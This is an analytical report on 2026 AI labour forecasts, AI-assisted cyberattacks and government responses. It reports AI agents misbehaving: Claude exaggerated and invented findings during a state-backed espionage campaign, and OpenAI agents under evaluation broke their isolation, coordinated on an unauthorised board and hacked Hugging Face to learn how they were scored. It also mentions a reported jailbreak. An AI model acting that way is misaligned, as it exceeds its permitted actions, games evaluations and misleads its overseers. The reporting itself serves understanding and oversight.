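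The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, meaning AI better than the top human experts at virtually every task, will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their main reason is METR's finding that the pace of progress inside Anthropic had nearly doubled, an increase METR thought was mostly due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such an acceleration by November. They were right to revise their forecast, but it could easily change again after moving so far in one quarter.

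In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that forecasts like these rely on tidy test tasks. He cites data from real work inside OpenAI and Google, which is messier. At OpenAI, models' time horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

If agents can take over whole roles, employers may be able to skip some of the reorganisation. An agent could use the same email account and software as the person it replaced and answer to the same manager. A new firm could also use agents from the start and undercut older rivals, forcing them to change faster than they wanted. Narayanan replies that people once hoped electric motors would be a drop-in replacement for steam power too. That precedent is less persuasive for the kind of AI Lifland and colleagues describe, which, unlike an electric motor, could help redesign the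 workplace.

Narayanan limits his framework to a world without a sudden break, such as AI rapidly improving itself. Some people who expect very rapid progress still agree with him that jobs would change more slowly than the technology. Tao Lin, an Anthropic safety researcher, predicts in UNIAN's article that superhuman AI could arrive within 15 months and eventually leave almost nobody able to find a job. Lin expects mass layoffs to come considerably later than the AI, because there would be too few robots and too little physical infrastructure. The disagreement is therefore more about whether such AI arrives soon than about how quickly employers could respond.

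It also matters whether AI does most of a job or all of it. In May 2026, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported that Amodei was changing his account of job losses, and linked the change to the Jevons paradox. This is the observation that people may use so much more of something when it becomes cheaper that total spending on it rises. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the tasks in a job at almost no cost, and the price of the work falls in proportion. If a 1% price cut raises demand by ε%, then

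new employment ÷ old employment = (1 − *s*)^(1 − ε)

When AI does half the tasks, employment rises by 41% if ε is 1.5 and falls by 29% if ε is 0.5. When AI does 90% of the tasks and ε is 1.5, employment more than triples. But once AI does all of them, employers need no workers, however much demand has grown. An occupation could therefore keep expanding until shortly before it collapsed, so healthy employment today is weak evidence about what would happen if agents learned the last few tasks. In practice, demand growth would probably slow long before prices fell by 90%.

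Other published estimates fall between the two accounts. The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) describes three scenarios from Anthropic researchers for white-collar unemployment in 2030. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects predictions from its forecasting community. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* reports the view of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project.

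| Forecast or scenario | What it covers | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, in Axios | US unemployment | 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Anthropic, in The National | White-collar unemployment | 2.9%, 4.5% or 17.9% | 2030 |
| Metaculus | Change in US employment | −0.5%, then −4% | 2030, then 2035 |
| Kokotajlo, in Sözcü | Mass unemployment | Begins | 2028 to 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance | Before 2028 |
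| Narayanan | Adaptation of firms and laws | Takes decades | No date |

If the labour force stayed the same size, a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would reduce employment by about 6%, more than ten times the fall that Metaculus forecasters expect by 2030. Anthropic's scenarios depend on how capable AI becomes and how widely firms adopt it, so the 17.9% is not a prediction. The company's model comes close to what its chief executive described only in that extreme case, and only for white-collar workers.

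### Counting the losses and helping the people affected

A government that can't choose between these forecasts can at least try to measure job losses as they happen. Employers cited AI as the reason for nearly 55,000 American layoffs in 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas figures reported by the Miami Herald. That is about 0.3% of the around 20 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary year. The count depends on what employers choose to announce. Some may blame AI to impress investors, and others may not mention it because they want to avoid bad publicity.

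New York State added a question about automation to its mandatory layoff notices in March 2025, and no employer ticked the box in the first several months. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. They would also have to report the workers they had retrained or hired because of AI, and the vacancies they had decided not to fill.

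Including unfilled vacancies is the most useful part of the bill, because the Stanford study suggests that losses begin with hiring. It's also the hardest part to comply with honestly. Axios asks its managers to explain why AI won't be doing a job before it approves the post, and a company with a similar rule could count the posts it refused. But most companies have no record of the people they didn't hire or why they didn't hire them.

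Better official statistics would measure job losses without relying on employers' explanations. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, covers the public data available for assessing AI's effects. Household surveys are too small to follow the people who seem most affected. If a monthly survey reached 1,000 young workers in exposed occupations, chance alone could move their number by about 6% either way, as much as the Stanford gap widened in a year. ADP's records are large enough, but they belong to a private company and cover only its customers. Government statisticians could track these workers better by combining payroll tax records with each worker's age and occupation, without first deciding whether AI was responsible.

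Amodei suggested paying for support with a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models, and admitted that the tax was against his own interest. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* quotes the economist Jared Bernstein's estimate that the industry's revenue is just under $300 billion. A 3% tax on all of it would raise about $9 billion a year, or $900 for each of the 10 million extra people out of work at the bottom of Amodei's range. Amodei thought the tax could eventually raise trillions, but revenue would have to grow enormously before the money was needed. Kokotajlo's group also wants to tax automation and use the proceeds for annual cash payments to people who lose their jobs.

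In Persuasion, Narayanan objected to planning only for mass joblessness because it makes ordinary measures, such as helping people learn new skills, seem pointless. He thinks these measures can work, though he accepts that governments are often slow to acknowledge problems. Exposed workers will also differ in how much help they need. In research by Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, described in Philenews, web designers and secretaries were similarly exposed to AI, but secretaries were among the roughly 6.1 million workers who would find it harder to move to another well-paid job.

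Support that starts automatically when unemployment rises doesn't require anyone to predict when job losses will come. The United States already has a limited version. In states that have adopted the option, people can receive extra weeks of unemployment benefit if the state's average unemployment rate over three months reaches 6.5% and is at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the two previous years. The losses Amodei described, if spread across the country, would easily trigger these payments.

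The Stanford gap would not set off a trigger based on national unemployment or benefit claims. It might add 0.4 points to the national unemployment rate, and graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefit. A trigger based on employment among young people in exposed occupations would respond sooner. It might also respond to a gap caused by interest rates, but this is a fairly small drawback because those graduates would need help too.

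A rule that requires unemployment to be rising would work badly if the job losses were permanent. Furman said it "terrifies" him that companies which lay people off in a recession might use AI instead of rehiring them, according to IBTimes UK. If a state's unemployment rate jumped to 8% and stayed there, after two years it would no longer be 10% above the earlier rate used for comparison, and the extra benefit would stop while people were still out of work.

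## Hacking: how 2026 overtook the forecasts

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI coding agent, and traced it to a group it believes was working for the Chinese state. The group was using Claude to break into computer networks and steal information. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

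Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

The percentage measures effort, so it understates how much the human operators mattered. Claude also exaggerated its findings and occasionally made them up, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Still, if people do only 10–20% of the work, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets.

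In 2023 the British government's analysts had called fully automated hacking by 2025 "unlikely". This campaign was not fully automated, because people still made the main decisions, but AI had still changed hacking a great deal by 2025. A later assessment by Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, did better. It expected that only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations in the near term, and the group behind this campaign was well funded and professionally organised. Anthropic thought less experienced groups could now potentially run similar attacks.

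Anthropic could investigate the campaign and ban the accounts involved because the group used Claude through the company's own service rather than running an open-weight model.

### How AISI measures hacking ability

A single campaign can't show how quickly AI is improving at hacking. The best public measure comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which adapted the time horizon that METR uses for software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and had experts estimate the times for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to estimate the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model can complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September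 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI gives each model a simple scaffold and only 2.5 million tokens per task. These limits make it possible to compare models, but the results understate what the models could do, as tests with larger token budgets have shown. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. When Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign that month, it cited tests in which cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. It then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both performed far above either trend.

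A rough calculation shows by how much. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, seven months after Sonnet 4.5. If the horizon starts at 16 minutes and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is

horizon = 16 minutes × 2^(*m* / *d*)

| When AISI made the estimate | Doubling time | Predicted horizon in April 2026 | Horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 29 minutes | Around the end of 2028 |
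| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 45 minutes | Late summer 2027 |

On every attempt, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Eight hours is 30 times as long as 16 minutes, or nearly five doublings. A security planner who trusted the February estimate would have expected about 18 months to prepare for a model at that level, but it arrived in two months.

The comparison is rough because AISI fits its curve to several models, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat above or below it. Six tasks are also very few. A model that could solve 80% of all tasks of this length would have a 26% chance of solving six chosen at random, and one that could solve only 61% would still have about a 5% chance. So Mythos Preview's perfect score doesn't quite prove that its 80% horizon is eight hours.

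Most of the human times for the long tasks are expert estimates, which may be wrong. Even if the experts guessed twice the true figure, so that the "eight-hour" tasks really take four, Mythos Preview would still have gained nearly four doublings in seven months. Errors in the estimates could therefore change the size of the jump substantially without eliminating it.

The test is also now too easy to measure how far both models exceeded the trend. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks every time, and the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. AISI therefore can't tell whether a model would begin to fail on 15-hour tasks or 100-hour ones.

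The earlier trend looks fairly solid. The pre-Mythos doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out, and AISI calculates a similar 4.2 months from METR's software tests. AISI doesn't know whether the two newest models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. An isolated jump seems less likely because two rival companies made it at nearly the same time. According to The Decoder, AISI regards the models' hacking ability as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If that's right, developers will keep improving hacking ability as they pursue those gains, even if they don't intend to.

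### Attacks on simulated networks

Finding one weakness is only part of an attack, so AISI also built two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must complete a long series of steps. The first, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It failed on the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the site's ordinary computer systems, so the result shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

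Anthropic then gave AISI a later saved version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

A small improvement in reliability at each step may explain the difference between the two checkpoints. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing three times in ten would require 96.3% reliability at each step, and finishing six times in ten would require 98.4%. With only ten attempts each, the difference could also be due to chance. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed, makes a real improvement more likely.

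Either way, a model's name and announcement date are a poor guide to what it can do. If a government had tested Mythos Preview in early April, its results would soon have been out of date, even though the model's name hadn't changed. The first version was also still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so even those results showed only the minimum it could do.

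Both ranges are easier than a real attack because the model starts with network access, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concluded that the first version could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI is similarly cautious about its trend, writing that the evidence doesn't show how the pace will change, when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well these abilities will work against "defended, real-world systems". It is now building ranges with active defences.

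### Restricted access, and what Mythos Preview found

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general release. Politico reported that the company had limited access because people might use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic deliberately created a release gap, which could give defenders time to find and fix flaws before criminals had a comparable tool.

How much time the restriction gave them depended on other developers. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. OpenAI offered a security-focused version, GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Two companies can restrict access for a while, but this stops working once anyone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

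The most striking use of Mythos Preview that Anthropic has described was in cryptography. The company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, reported that the model and one researcher had found a new attack on HAWK. HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or software update comes from the right sender. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers and was a candidate to become a US standard. Experts had examined it for two years without finding this weakness. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

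The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength as an exponent, so a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2^128 steps to break. Halving the strength cuts that to about 2^64 steps, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

Many criminals couldn't afford $100,000, but a government easily could. The result also weakens the common argument that a design must be sound because experts have studied it for years. It is less informative about attacks on companies, because the model could take its time studying HAWK's published mathematics with no defender reacting. The outcome was about as good as defenders could hope for, since HAWK was not yet in use and nobody had to install a fix.

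### The Hugging Face break-in

In the same month, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, rather than stealing the answers.

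The Hugging Face break-in provides some evidence on the question AISI could not answer with its ranges, because the target was a working company, not a simulation. It's hard to generalise from, though, because hundreds of agents working together are a very different attacker from a single model in a range, and one successful break-in can't show how often such attacks would fail.

The break-in also happened without any criminal or spy getting hold of a model. The delay between ability and harm was therefore almost zero, and restricting public access to the model would not have prevented the break-in.

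### What attackers did in autumn 2026

Meanwhile, many more criminals and spies were starting to use AI agents. Many of them used ARTEX, a scaffold that a developer known as Autumn-27 had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. It was meant for penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a network with its owner's permission. ARTEX has to connect to another developer's AI model because it doesn't contain one.

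On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the bureau found that attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. It warned that people with little expertise could now carry out sophisticated attacks and that small groups could run several campaigns at once. In some cases, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that this figure describes the fastest cases, not the average.

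Some reports made the damage sound greater than it was. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that an attack on ConnectWise, a company whose software firms use to manage other firms' computers, had given attackers access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes these cases as attempted sign-ins. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* says the security company Huntress identified at least 162 actual breaches.

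| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Known breaches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude Code, 2025 | About 30 | "A handful" | Unclear |
| Vapor Panda, using ARTEX | More than 200, in 14 countries | At least 9 | About 4–5% |
| ConnectWise customers | More than 2,250 | At least 162 | About 7% |

The shares are approximate, because investigators may have missed some breaches and targets. Most attempts appear to fail, but when each one takes very little money or effort, attacks can be worthwhile even if more than nine in ten fail.

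Some attacks seriously damaged privacy. Attackers took the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions that lacked basic protections. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The gang stole about 8.2 million records in these attacks, mostly using ARTEX.

Britain's NCSC reported a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that attackers had knocked some services offline and broken into some systems. The NCSC thought attackers could now work more quickly, persistently and cheaply. They were not using newly discovered flaws. The security firm Infrawatch counted 8,105 machines running ARTEX and similar tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic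 Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, though some of those machines may belong to legitimate testers.

Switzerland confirmed its first cases on 24 November. The country's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, said in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* that the attacks had affected companies and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors, and that every attack it knew of had succeeded. Three days later, *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026) reported five attacks, of which three targeted infrastructure operators and two succeeded. The agency's director, Florian Schütz, mentioned no serious disruption, and nobody had identified the attackers, according to Le Soir.

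The early success rate of 100% was probably inflated because successful attacks were more likely to be reported. A company that discovers an intruder tells the authorities, but one whose firewall blocks an AI agent may never know about the attempt. The true number of attempts in Switzerland is probably well above five, and the true success rate well below 100%.

### Whether the totals show a rise

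National statistics can't yet confirm a wave of AI-assisted attacks. In the year to August 2026, Britain's NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, and 337 of the incidents needed its help, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* gives figures for the year before:

| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 |
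|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 |
| Incidents needing the NCSC's support | 429 | 337 |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 |

The fall from 204 to 80 is not good evidence that Britain became safer. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, told a conference in Glasgow in spring 2026 that the agency was still handling four nationally significant incidents a week, much the same as the previous October. At that rate, Britain would have passed 80 before the conference began. A change in how the agency classifies incidents may explain the discrepancy.

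The timing is a bigger problem, because the British year ended on 31 August, just as the ARTEX campaigns were starting. Swiss incident reports also fell in the first half of 2026, though they stayed high, according to ICTjournal's *Les cybermenaces continuent de peser sur la Suisse* (2026). These figures suggest that AI had caused no great surge in reported attacks by the summer, but they don't cover the autumn.

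On 3 November the NCSC issued a new warning. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the agency thought it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. On the government's probability scale, "highly likely" means 80–90%. Ransomware locks a victim's data until they pay.

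Three weeks later, Switzerland had confirmed AI-assisted attacks on its infrastructure operators. These don't fulfil the British forecast, which was about attacks on Britain and, in one part, specifically about ransomware. But the broader warning of an "AI-powered" attack on infrastructure leaves unclear how much of the work AI must do, and whether a breach of a power company's office computers would count if the electricity supply wasn't interrupted. The 2023 British forecast about "fully automated" hacking was vague in the same way.

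The harm so far is real but limited. None of these alerts describes deaths, or losses anywhere near the tens of billions of pounds that the House of Lords committee called catastrophic. The committee judged such harm "not likely" within three years, a period that ends in February 2027, and that judgement has held up to now. Its expectation that AI would mainly make existing crimes easier and cheaper has also held up well.

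### Old models with a new tool

Most of the attacks probably didn't follow from the jump in ability that AISI measured in the spring. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX most often connected it to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which were cheap and reasonably capable and had no visible safeguards against this use. Attackers mostly looked for easily guessed or leaked passwords, careless settings and flaws that were already public, which a model can do without being able to finish a 32-step attack.

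ARTEX made it convenient to use such models against many targets at once, and attackers were using it within two months of its release. The developer took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version remained in circulation, and the Swiss agency reported that the number of such agents accessible online had almost doubled since October. As one would expect of a capabilities overhang, much of the necessary ability already existed, and the harm came when somebody released a scaffold that made it easy to use, which a forecaster watching only the strongest new models would have missed.

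The NCSC's earlier forecast was therefore only partly right. As it had predicted, most groups other than the leading states used or adapted commercial and open-source models. Some state-backed groups do so too. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC has observed Russian hackers retraining open models instead of building new ones. But relatively unskilled groups did a great deal of damage without the "full potential" that the NCSC had expected only capable states to reach.

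Stronger open models could make the next wave worse. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best ones by about three months on average, in which case one comparable to Mythos Preview would have been due in July 2026. Bengio and colleagues' older estimate of about a year would put it in April 2027. Both figures are for AI ability in general, and the delay for hacking could be longer or shorter. Developers of open models may have concentrated on other skills, but if hacking ability is a by-product of better coding and reasoning, their models may gain it without anyone aiming for it.

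The delay also matters less if most attackers can't afford to run a large model for millions of tokens per target. DeepSeek's Flash models were popular partly because they were cheap. A powerful open model might at first be useful mainly to states and well-funded gangs, and then to other attackers as prices fall.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Defenders can use the same models. AISI reports that they have become significantly better at finding vulnerabilities. In a British government pilot described in techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, frontier AI found hundreds of potential flaws in government code. Defenders also have fuller access to their own software, an advantage Kapoor and Narayanan pointed to, and can test it before release.

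But somebody has to check each potential flaw, write a fix and get users to install it. The NCSC warns that AI-assisted discovery is useful only to organisations with the staff and procedures to deal with the results, as Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports. Recipients also have to act on the NCSC's own warnings. It has sent 110,000 notifications and alerts about a set of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

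Many organisations are slow to apply security fixes. DCOD's *Rapport OFCS : Akira s'impose comme le prédateur numéro 1 en Suisse* (2026) reports that Swiss cases involving the ransomware group Akira rose from 7 in the first half of 2025 to 26 in the second. Akira mainly exploited a security-device flaw that had been public since summer 2024. A fix was available, but many organisations had not installed it or had not changed their passwords afterwards. The group did not need advanced AI to exploit a flaw that victims had failed to fully address for a year.

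Faster attacks change the risk most for organisations that are fairly careful. Suppose a software maker announces a flaw and a fix on the same day. An organisation is exposed for

days exposed = days until it installs the fix − days until attackers can use the flaw

or for no time at all if the fix comes first. The table compares attackers who need 20 days with attackers who need one. The numbers are invented.

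| Organisation installs the fix after | Days exposed, slow attackers | Days exposed, fast attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 0 | 13 |
| 30 days | 10 | 29 |
| 365 days | 345 | 364 |

An organisation that takes two weeks to patch its software used to be safe and no longer is. One that takes a year was already vulnerable, and the main change for it is that attackers can now target many more organisations like it.

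Switzerland's advice to install critical fixes on internet-facing systems within 24 hours therefore makes sense, but many organisations will struggle to follow it. An update can break other software, and a hospital or power station can't simply switch off its systems to find out. Attackers don't have these worries, a difference that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, calls an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He argues that the obstacles to automating defence are mostly organisational, so AI-enabled attacks may grow while automated defence struggles to keep up. He suggests that organisations start by automating low-risk work, such as advising staff, and keep improving their security by traditional means.

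There is a good argument, though, that familiar measures would have stopped many of the autumn's intrusions. These include requiring a second proof of identity at login and taking unnecessary systems off the internet, and organisations can adopt them without waiting for better AI. Schütz points out that an AI agent can't get into a system that has no flaw, and techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports that the NCSC found no AI use in real attacks that had enabled a new class of attack.

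That advice may fit later attacks less well than it fits those of 2026. HAWK showed that a model could find a weakness that experts had missed for years, and nobody can install a fix for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Defenders would need to search their software before attackers with that ability do, using a model at least as good. Restricting access to models such as Mythos Preview gives defenders a chance to do so.

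Attackers will probably gain more than defenders over the next few years. They can use a new model or scaffold on the day they get it, while defenders have to repair an enormous amount of old software, some of it in equipment that its makers no longer support. The balance could shift later, because developers can use AI to remove flaws from new software before anyone installs it. Well-funded organisations will benefit first. The NCSC expects organisations with old technology and little money to fall further behind and become more attractive targets.

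## 2026: governments act before the evidence settles

On 29 January 2026, about ten weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Baroness Lloyd, a British minister, told the House of Lords that the government could not be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years. She was answering a call for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. One peer accused the government of a "wait and see" approach, and another complained that ministers had promised binding regulation in July 2024 but had produced neither a consultation nor a draft law (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lloyd replied that AISI had tested more than 30 models, and declined to speculate about legislation. Three days earlier, when a peer asked her what superintelligent AI might do to the economy and jobs, she described AISI's research but gave no estimate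 (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*).

By April ministers had changed their tone. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They asked them to plan for rapid growth in AI's hacking ability over the next year, citing AISI's estimate that this ability was doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At the new rate it would grow eightfold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold at the old rate.

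The January and April statements are consistent, because the peers had asked about a kind of AI that nobody could test, while the letter was about an ability that AISI had measured and published. But AISI had already shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February, so most of the acceleration was known before Mythos Preview. Ministers seem to have acted on it only when prompted by a striking new model.

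In their letter, the ministers asked firms to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for free official warnings, but did not require them to. The government recommended the same precautions against ordinary hackers, so firms would lose little by taking them if the forecast proved wrong. A week later the communications regulator, Ofcom, told operators of essential services in a letter that Mythos Preview was "incrementally" better than earlier models at exploiting flaws. The ministers had written "substantially", though both letters summarised the same evaluation.

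### Orders and requests in Washington

Just Security reports that President Trump withdrew a draft order on AI in May, hours before he was due to sign it, because he worried it would slow American companies in their race with China. He signed a later version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered", using a classified test of hacking ability.

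The early access lasts up to 30 days and comes before a developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", so public release may come even later. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. It covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model with ordinary hacking skills but exceptional knowledge of biology.

Other parts of the order depend less on any estimate of what AI can do. The order sets up a clearinghouse to check newly found software flaws and coordinate fixes, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. These measures may be the most useful in the order, since AI can now find flaws faster than people fix them.

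Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed a much broader restriction. In a letter, it told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in hacking, biology and AI research. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

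In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and reported that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the finding reportedly came from Amazon researchers, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate.

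Anthropic's argument is good but not conclusive. If other models find the same flaws, the demonstration shows no uplift. But a demonstration is only a lower bound on what a jailbreak makes possible, and a jailbreak that exposes minor flaws in one program might expose serious flaws in another. To settle the question, somebody would have had to run the jailbreak on harder targets and compare the results with those of rival models. If the government did this before acting, it did not publish the results.

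The department relaxed the controls in stages. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, it allowed access for selected partners, including their foreign employees, on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The two sides negotiated these terms privately, so other developers could not tell what would have satisfied the department.

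Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it had shown officials the models' capabilities and was limiting the release at their request, but that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

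Agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, which places no restrictions on open models after their release. A source familiar with the talks told Axios that companies would take part to stay in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers have no reason to care about. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

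| Step in 2026 | Main evidence | What officials published |
|---|---|---|
| British letter, 15 April | AISI's tests | Results and methods |
| US order, 2 June | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | The order, but not the standard for a covered model |
| Export controls, 12 June | A reported jailbreak of Fable 5 | No specific threat |
| Limit on GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI's preview for officials | No public finding |
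| Voluntary framework, August | The NSA's classified test | Not the framework itself |

The most drastic step had the least public evidence to support it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a jailbreak would help attackers, but that doesn't explain why the criteria must also be secret. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the tests classified but publish a rough measure of computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether the government would review their models.

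### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress thinks these steps add up to a licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether participating developers can also share their models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because AISI depends on American companies' voluntary cooperation.

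In his longer argument for the Center for American Progress, Conner says that no single step creates a licence, but that the government now sets a standard, influences who gets a model first and tells a company when it may release the model to everyone. OpenAI agreed to the limit on GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he worries that a president could use the same unpublished process to favour a political ally or punish a critic. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Pentagon decision.

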